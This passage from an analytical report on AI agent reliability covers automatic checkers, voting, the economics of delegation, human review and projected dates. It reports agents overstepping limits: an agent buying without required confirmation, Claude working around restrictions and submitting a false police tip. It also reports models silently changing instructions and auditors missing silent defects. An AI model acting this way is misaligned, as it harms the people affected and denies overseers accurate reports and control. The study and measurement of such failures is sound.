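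The number checker missed two errors because the agent's program calculated something slightly different from what the sentence described. In one case, both the program and the text counted 14 series by including variants, when the text should have counted only the 12 distinct ones. Such programs can also mislead auditors. When Nguyen and Bagci repeated an earlier audit without showing the auditor the agents' programs, the auditor disagreed with 17 of the 40 errors reported in the first audit. In about ten of those cases, the first auditor had followed a program that calculated the wrong quantity.

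A checker's findings also have to affect what the agent does next. Nguyen and Bagci had models review papers containing five wrong numbers. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, but the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. An agent that revises its work to raise that score has little reason to correct the wrong numbers.

### Proofs that a computer can check

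In mathematics, software can check a model's proof without repeating the model's errors in logic. A proof in the formal language Lean spells out every step, and a small program accepts it only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents used Lean to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic reports that the agents took 11 days, wrote 13 million lines and proved 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,500. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and has no unproved steps.

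If a single wrong theorem could ruin the proof and nothing checked for errors, the agents would need an error rate of about one in 43,000 to have even a 50% chance of success. With Lean checking their work, they could fail at a theorem many times. Failed attempts used time and computing power, but they could not enter the proof and mislead agents working on later theorems.

The checker also made it easier to divide the work. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory whose members helped build the project's platform, describes a tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. Agents could work on separate branches at once and rely on any result that Lean had accepted.

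AxiomProver, a tool from Axiom Math, also writes its proofs in Lean. Researchers give it a problem in ordinary language, and it translates the problem into Lean and develops a proof, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). Five leading journals have accepted its proofs, along with articles people wrote about them.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intended, so it would accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. But people can check the final statement and its definitions far more quickly than the millions of lines of proof. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, fits in one sentence. The Fermat project therefore shows that agents can complete very long tasks reliably when a program can verify every step and people can verify the goal.

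### Ordinary work that a program can partly check

Software comes closest to mathematics in how easily work can be checked, because programmers can run tests after every change. *PatchWrite* (2026) describes a pattern that other fields could copy. An agent makes one small edit, a program applies a pass-or-fail check, and the system restores the previous version if the edit fails. Examples include editing a contract clause and then running a compliance check, and changing one part of a database and then checking its structure.

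*From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (2026) applies the pattern to web pages that are difficult for disabled people to use. The system keeps a repair only if it reduces the number of accessibility faults and introduces no new kind of fault. In a test that used scripted repairs instead of a model's, it rejected all 126 harmful ones. The system can only find faults that its accessibility checker recognises.

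A treasurer could check the Hack Club ledger with a simple program that compares the payments before and after the assistant splits the file by category. Each payment should appear exactly once, with the same date, payee and amount. The program would catch missing payments and changed amounts, the kinds of damage found in DELEGATE-52, but it would not detect a payment in the wrong category, such as rent filed under travel.

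Programs can also limit what an agent may change, even when they can't evaluate the new text. *RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on documents written in LaTeX, a typesetting language. A model first used the user's instruction to set which files the agent could edit, how many lines it could change and which passages it had to keep. A program then enforced those limits. In some runs, the researchers introduced faults, such as a change by a co-author while the agent was working.

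| Editing method | Tasks completed safely | Faults that reached the document |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole file | 4% | 0 |
| Replace exact passages, without enforced limits | 26% to 32% | 120 to 132 in 180 runs |
| Replace exact passages, with enforced limits | 84% to 89% | 0 |

Having a second model review the limits did not help. Safe completion was 84% with the review and 89% without it. The zeros show that targeted edits alone offer little protection when something else goes wrong. They don't mean the edited text was correct, because the test used three small models and faults that the limits could detect.

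More thorough checks are possible, but someone has to write them. The *DocOps* checkers agreed with a human reviewer on 122 of 128 results, but Jiang and colleagues needed a separate checker for each job. Writing a checker is easier to justify for a monthly report than for a one-off request. Some qualities are also hard to check automatically. METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of the quality of documentation, which is written in ordinary prose.

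### Repeated attempts

A system can also make several attempts at a task and choose among them. If a checker can always recognise a correct result, only one attempt needs to succeed. On the business tasks described earlier, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once in twenty tries on 89% of tasks. With such a checker and twenty tries, this small model would therefore score well above the 67% that Claude Opus 5 achieved on single tries. The checker would not help with the other 11%, which the model failed every time.

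When no checker exists, a system can take a vote. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) divided a version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle into single moves. At each move, the system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of the others. If the model is right with probability p and all its wrong answers agree, which is the worst case, the chance that the wrong answer wins is

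1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k)

A model that is right 90% of the time per step has almost no chance of completing even 100 steps unaided. If it answers each step repeatedly until one answer leads by five votes, it has a 98% chance of completing 1,000 steps. Requiring a lead of eight votes gives about the same chance of completing a million steps. This takes about ten calls to the model per step, only about 60% more than a lead of five requires.

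Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model misreads an instruction in the same way on most tries, voting makes the system more likely to give the wrong answer than a single try would. The system also has to recognise when two answers are the same. That is easy for a puzzle move, but two good summaries of a report may have almost no sentences in common. Finally, someone has to divide the task into small steps in advance, which is often the hard part of real work.

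### What lower prices can buy

If the price of running a model falls tenfold, ten attempts cost what one used to. A user could spend the saving on a vote at every step, a separate audit or a more capable model. The best choice depends on the checker. The number checker in *PaperAnchor* makes no model calls and usually finishes in under a second, so price hardly limits its use. Price limits an audit by a large model more, because the audit adds a second long run for every draft.

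Spending more on a single attempt can bring little improvement. On a coding leaderboard from Snorkel AI, GPT-6 Astra solved 32 of 196 stages by the strictest measure at very high effort and 29 at medium effort. Each stage cost $3.87 at very high effort and $1.33 at medium. Two medium attempts would cost less than one at very high effort, but the leaderboard doesn't show how many stages two attempts would solve.

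Lower prices help least when only a person can choose the best result, because each extra attempt adds review time even if it costs almost nothing to generate.

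## When delegation pays and how far faster progress moves the date

Reviewing an agent's work can cost more than running the agent, so the decision to delegate depends on prices as well as reliability. Delegation pays when the labour it saves is worth more than the expected cost of unnoticed errors. For a job that takes $200 of a person's time, the model needs a success rate of about 80% if an unnoticed error costs $1,000, and 99% if it costs $20,000. Models would get from 80% to 99% in about 16 months at METR's pace of progress, or about four years at the pace of the document-editing results.

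### The break-even success rate

Let h be the cost of having a person do the task, m the cost of running the model, p the chance that the model's result is correct, and L the loss from an error that nobody notices. If the person never makes mistakes, doing the work by hand costs h. Delegating it without review costs, on average,

m + (1 − p)L

which is less than h when

p > 1 − (h − m) / L

Suppose a set of ledger edits would take $200 of the treasurer's time or $5 of model time. Delegating saves $195. If an error costs $1,000, the model must succeed more than 80.5% of the time for delegation to pay. If an error costs $20,000, it must succeed more than 99.0% of the time.

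The loss from an error depends on how the work is used. A payment filed under the wrong category may take an hour to correct in an internal draft but lead to a penalty in a tax return. An organisation may also be legally liable for the error. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which Rabanser and four colleagues sent to the US standards agency NIST, cites a 2024 Canadian ruling that held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot told a customer.

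Obvious failures cost much less. If the assistant stops with an error message, the treasurer does the edits by hand and loses only the $5. If every failure were like that, delegation would pay at any success rate above m/h, or 2.5%. The agents inside OpenAI completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, so they could save a lot of work as long as researchers can quickly tell which tasks failed.

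People make mistakes too. If the person gets the job wrong with probability q, at the same loss, the condition becomes

p > 1 − q − (h − m) / L

With a human error rate of 2%, the required success rate falls from 80.5% to 78.5% for the $1,000 error and from 99.0% to 97.0% for the $20,000 one. The larger the loss, the less the saved labour matters, and the closer the required success rate comes to the person's own. This assumes that a model's errors cost no more than a person's. They may cost more, because a treasurer who typed in a doubtful figure might remember it later.

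### What review adds

Suppose a reviewer costs r, catches a share d of the errors, and pays f to fix each one. The average cost of delegation is then

m + r + (1 − p)(d × f + (1 − d) × L)

The table shows the cheapest choice at different success rates, assuming that review costs $50 and catches 80% of errors, that fixing an error means redoing the job for $200, and that people's own work has no errors.

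| Loss from an unnoticed error | Do it by hand | Delegate with review | Delegate without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | below 60% | 60% to 92% | above 92% |
| $20,000 | below 96.5% | 96.5% to 99.7% | above 99.7% |

Review makes it worthwhile to use less reliable models, but how much it helps depends on what share of the errors the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches half of them, the model needs a success rate of 98.6% in the $20,000 case, hardly lower than the 99.0% it needs without review. Review also costs the same $50 however rare errors become, so it eventually costs more than it saves.

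Models with almost the same accuracy can need very different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test called READY in which two systems were 0.3 points apart when they worked alone. To reach the same target of 76%, one needed human review on 39.2% of its work and the other on 29.6%, possibly because the second was better at flagging doubtful results. At $50 a review, the difference comes to $4,800 per 1,000 tasks, nearly as much as the $5,000 cost of running the model on all of them.

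### Whether reviewers catch the errors

Reviewers may catch fewer than the assumed 80% of errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) recorded what 36 people did, where they looked and how confident they felt during programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks that could not have exposed the fault, and some saw evidence of a defect but misread it. Participants in an earlier study of 12 users accepted plausible results without examining them closely and realised this only afterwards.

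Better displays may make review faster without making it more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's record of its steps. With a typical long display, participants missed small errors that had large effects. With a new design that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. In the formula, the design lowered r and left d about the same, which still saves time. The extra confidence is a risk, though, because a reviewer who feels sure has less reason to look again.

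*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing finished output cannot reliably catch agents' errors, and that people need to supervise agents while they work. Such supervision would help with irreversible actions, such as payments, but it also takes more of a person's time, which raises r and reduces the saving.

People may also check less carefully as errors become rarer. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research on automation complacency by Parasuraman and Riley (1997) and Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), which found that people who monitor highly reliable machines verify less as the failure rate drops. This could cancel some of the benefit of a better model. Suppose 10% of a model's results are wrong and a reviewer catches 90% of the errors, so 1% of results contain a missed error. If a new model is wrong only 2% of the time, but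 the reviewer has relaxed and catches only 20% of the errors, 1.6% of results contain a missed error.

Those numbers are invented, and the evidence for complacency comes from older kinds of automation. *Looks Fine to Me* compared types of error, not error rates, so it doesn't show whether the people who oversee language models become less careful as the models improve. An organisation can measure this by planting a few known mistakes in the work it sends for review and counting how many the reviewers correct.

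### Why autonomy raises the requirement

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with an agent's autonomy. They distinguish augmentation, where a person approves the output before it takes effect, from automation, where the agent's output is the final action. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable as an autonomous system. In their view, coding assistants have been widely adopted despite being far from perfectly reliable because a person approves their output.

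In the $20,000 example, removing the reviewer raises the average cost of an error from $4,160 to $20,000. It also means that later edits can build on an error before anyone notices it. A treasurer who checks every edit can undo a bad one, but after twenty unchecked edits, the treasurer has to find the first bad one and redo the work that depended on it.

An autonomous agent usually also has wider access, so its worst mistake does more damage. If each task saves $195, the 99.9% to 99.999% reliability that the Princeton researchers consider necessary for high-stakes unsupervised work is the break-even point for errors that cost $195,000 to $19.5 million. An error in running a power grid could plausibly cost that much, but an error in a charity's ledger could not. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 already ties the permitted probability of failure to the seriousness of the consequences,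 and the Princeton researchers want similar guidance for agents.

### Rare severe failures

The formula gives every unnoticed error the same cost, which is a poor description of agents that can act on the outside world. Suppose an agent saves $195 on each task but does $5 million of damage once in 10,000 runs. The damage averages $500 per task, so the agent loses money overall, although these failures lower its success rate by only a hundredth of a percentage point. This is why Rabanser and colleagues score safety separately. The average also understates the risk to a small organisation that could not survive a single $5 million loss.

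Real incidents have mostly done much less damage than that. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the required user confirmation. In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described actions Claude had taken on real websites, including some US government sites, during tests and internal work. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. Fortune reported that the tip took two months to detect and report.

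Anthropic called the impact minimal, and the police site marked the tip as spam. But Anthropic also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, so a few bad runs interrupted a lot of work that had been going well. A company that estimates L from direct damage alone will leave out this kind of disruption.

Testing cannot easily rule such failures out. To be 95% confident that a severe failure happens less than once in 10,000 runs, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without one, which would cost $150,000 at $5 each. Limiting what the agent can do is usually cheaper. The Princeton response calls the ability to undo an agent's actions especially important when no person checks them before they take effect. Another option is a sandbox, an isolated environment that the agent can't act outside. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but laborious,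 because someone has to configure each new capability.

### How much autonomy people grant

Most organisations still keep agents under close supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people worldwide, in which the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including the burden of checking its work.

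In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people use Claude Code. New users let it act without approving individual steps in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose with experience, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Experienced users did not intervene much more often than new users.

Anthropic concluded that people allow models less autonomy than the models could handle, which it calls a "deployment overhang". It pointed to METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks of nearly five hours with a 50% success rate. If errors came at a steady rate, the model could reach a 99% success rate only on tasks of up to about four minutes. Users for whom the model's mistakes would be expensive therefore had good reason to supervise it closely, and their caution is weak evidence of an overhang.

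Trust may explain only part of the growth in autonomy. The study, as reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), notes that Claude Code's default settings then required approval for every action, so some of the change may have come from users adjusting the settings to their preferences as they learned the product. Anthropic has since made auto mode, in which software screens the agent's actions in place of the user, the default for most subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. Users had been approving 97% of the agent's requests for permission, and Anthropic suggests that many did so out of habit. But most of the requests were probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the high approval rate doesn't prove this.

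According to the same announcement, business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. Customers chose whether to adopt it, so the more productive teams may have adopted it first, and the figure doesn't measure how many of the changes were correct. Now that autonomy is the default, the share of sessions that run without approval will also be weaker evidence of how much users trust the agent.

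### A date from the length of tasks

If the 99% horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a model could do a full day's work at 99% reliability between March and August 2028. This projection starts from the 50% horizon of 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026. Under the earlier conversions, the matching 99% horizon is 23 minutes if errors come at a steady rate, or 8 minutes on a logistic curve. Reaching eight hours takes 4.4 doublings (16 months) from 23 minutes, or 5.9 doublings (21 months) from 8 minutes.

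This projection assumes that the 99% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon. METR expects this, although the 80% horizon has recently grown more slowly. The table shows how far other assumptions move the date.

| Starting 50% horizon | Curve | Doubling time | 99% horizon reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 h (METR) | Steady failure rate | 3.6 months | March 2028 |
| 27 h (METR) | Logistic | 3.6 months | August 2028 |
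| 27 h (METR) | Weibull, k = 0.6 | 3.6 months | May 2029 |
| 27 h (METR) | Steady failure rate | 6.8 months | May 2029 |
| 27 h (METR) | Logistic | 6.8 months | March 2030 |
| 2 h 13 min (OpenAI's own work) | Steady failure rate | 3.6 months | March 2029 |
| 2 h 13 min (OpenAI's own work) | Logistic | 3.6 months | August 2029 |

The slower doubling time is the average for 2019 to 2025, and progress could well return to it. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, argued that progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of spending on computing power. The last two rows start from the horizon implied by OpenAI's October success rates, which is about a twelfth of METR's. That delays the date by only a year, because a twelvefold gap is three and a half doublings at this pace.

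For the same reason, errors in the horizons move the date less than one might expect. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) warns that its results have become more sensitive to choices in the analysis. One correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which would move the date by about five weeks. Even the largest systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered, a factor of 2.3, would move it by about four months.

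The projected date might also be too late. The projection starts between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks hardly get harder as they get longer. If models passed through the rest of that range almost at once, only the four doublings from 30 minutes to eight hours would remain, and they would take about 14 months.

### A date from document editing

The editing benchmark gives a later date. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, the average loss after 20 edits fell from 85.3% to 28.5% in 16 months, halving about every 10 months. Measured from GPT-4.1, it halved about every 13 months. Laban and colleagues require 98% retention, or a 2% loss, which is 3.8 more halvings from 28.5%. At those rates, OpenAI's models would reach that level between June 2029 and June 2030, 39 to 51 months after March 2026.

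There are no newer scores to update this calculation with, and the date depends heavily on which model the halving rate is measured from. The loss halved every 8 months counting from GPT-5, which would put the date at October 2028, but every 17 months counting from o1, which would put it at September 2031. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost less than GPT-5.4, so a projection starting from its score would give a date six to eight months earlier at the main rates.

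Part of the disagreement with METR arises because average loss can't exceed 100%, which makes it a poor measure of how fast weak models make mistakes. GPT-4o lost 85% of the content in 20 edits, so a model with twice its error rate could not have lost twice as much. If each model lost content at a steady rate, GPT-4o lost about 9% per edit, GPT-4.1 3.5% and GPT-5.4 1.7%. These rates halved every 6 to 10 months. At that pace, reaching 98% retention would take 26 to 42 months from March 2026. The early end, May 2028, falls within METR's range.

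The rest of the gap probably reflects a real difference in the work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It cautions that progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up as much. Most of the editing domains are outside programming, and the models edited without tools or a checker, whereas METR tests agents that can run their code and try again.

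The date when the average reaches 98% is a poor guide to when any one kind of document will. Most models had already met the 98% standard for Python. If losses keep halving every 10 to 13 months, a domain where a model keeps 96% of the content will reach 98% in about a year, while one where it keeps 50% will take four to five years. The average will get there later than most domains because a few hard ones pull it down. If 51 domains were at 99.5% and one was at 20%, the average would still be just under 98%.

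### How the loss changes the date

The date when delegation becomes worthwhile can depend as much on the loss from an error as on the choice of trend. If the loss is ten times larger, the permitted error rate is ten times lower, and reaching it takes 3.3 more halvings. That adds one year if the error rate on a given task halves every 3.6 months, and about three years if it halves every 10 to 13 months.

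Delegation pays sooner if someone reviews the model's work. In the $20,000 example, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors lowers the required success rate from 99.0% to 96.5%. This brings the date forward by about 7 months at the faster pace and by 18 to 24 months at the slower one. If progress on real work is slow, as Naam argues, organisations have more to gain from building good review now, because better models will take longer to make it unnecessary.

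### Waiting for a threshold or re-testing at each release

An organisation could wait until models pass a published standard, such as 98% retention or a 99% horizon of eight hours. It would then need no tests of its own and would not have to redesign its work every few months for a new model. Testing agents properly is expensive, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes reliable coverage of their multi-step behaviour as unaffordable for most organisations that deploy them. Forecasts of progress have also been unstable, as Cotra found within weeks, so plans built on an expected date could easily fail.

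Waiting loses money, though, when a particular job is ready to delegate earlier than average. If the model already succeeds 99% of the time on a treasurer's 100 jobs a year, and an error costs $1,000, the treasurer would give up $18,500 a year by waiting.

The alternative is to try each new release on one's own past work. The Princeton response recommends repeating reliability tests at regular intervals, because an update can make an agent less dependable in ways that its accuracy doesn't reveal. In a December 2026 test, for example, AlShikh (*I Know Better Than You*, 2026) gave 15 models 145 clear and lawful business requests and counted how often they weakened or changed an instruction without saying so. Two of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, did this on 42.8% and 29.7% of requests, while the other 13 averaged 5.8%. When challenged on 65 of these changes, the Claude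 models admitted in about three quarters of cases that they had substituted their own judgment.

Some of those changes may have improved the documents, but a manager who files a contract without rereading it needs it to contain the agreed terms. A company that switched to Opus 5.5 because of its higher scores elsewhere could have been worse off, but it could easily have checked. If the 42.8% rate applied to its own work, the company would have had a more than 99% chance of finding at least one such change by carefully comparing ten requests with their results.

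Re-testing is less practical when a job requires a higher success rate. Fourteen successes in a row give 95% confidence that a model succeeds more than 80% of the time. The same confidence takes 299 successes in a row for a 99% success rate and 2,995 for 99.9%. If a program can mark the results, 299 runs at $5 each cost about $1,500, which the savings from eight delegated jobs would repay. If a person has to review each run for $50, the test costs about $16,000 and is worth repeating at every release only if the job is frequent.

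Re-testing therefore suits common jobs with moderate losses, where a modest sample can show whether the model is safe enough, and it may already be. It works badly for rare jobs and for errors so expensive that no affordable test could show the model is safe. For those, it makes more sense to wait, or to let the agent prepare the work and have a person approve it before anything takes effect.
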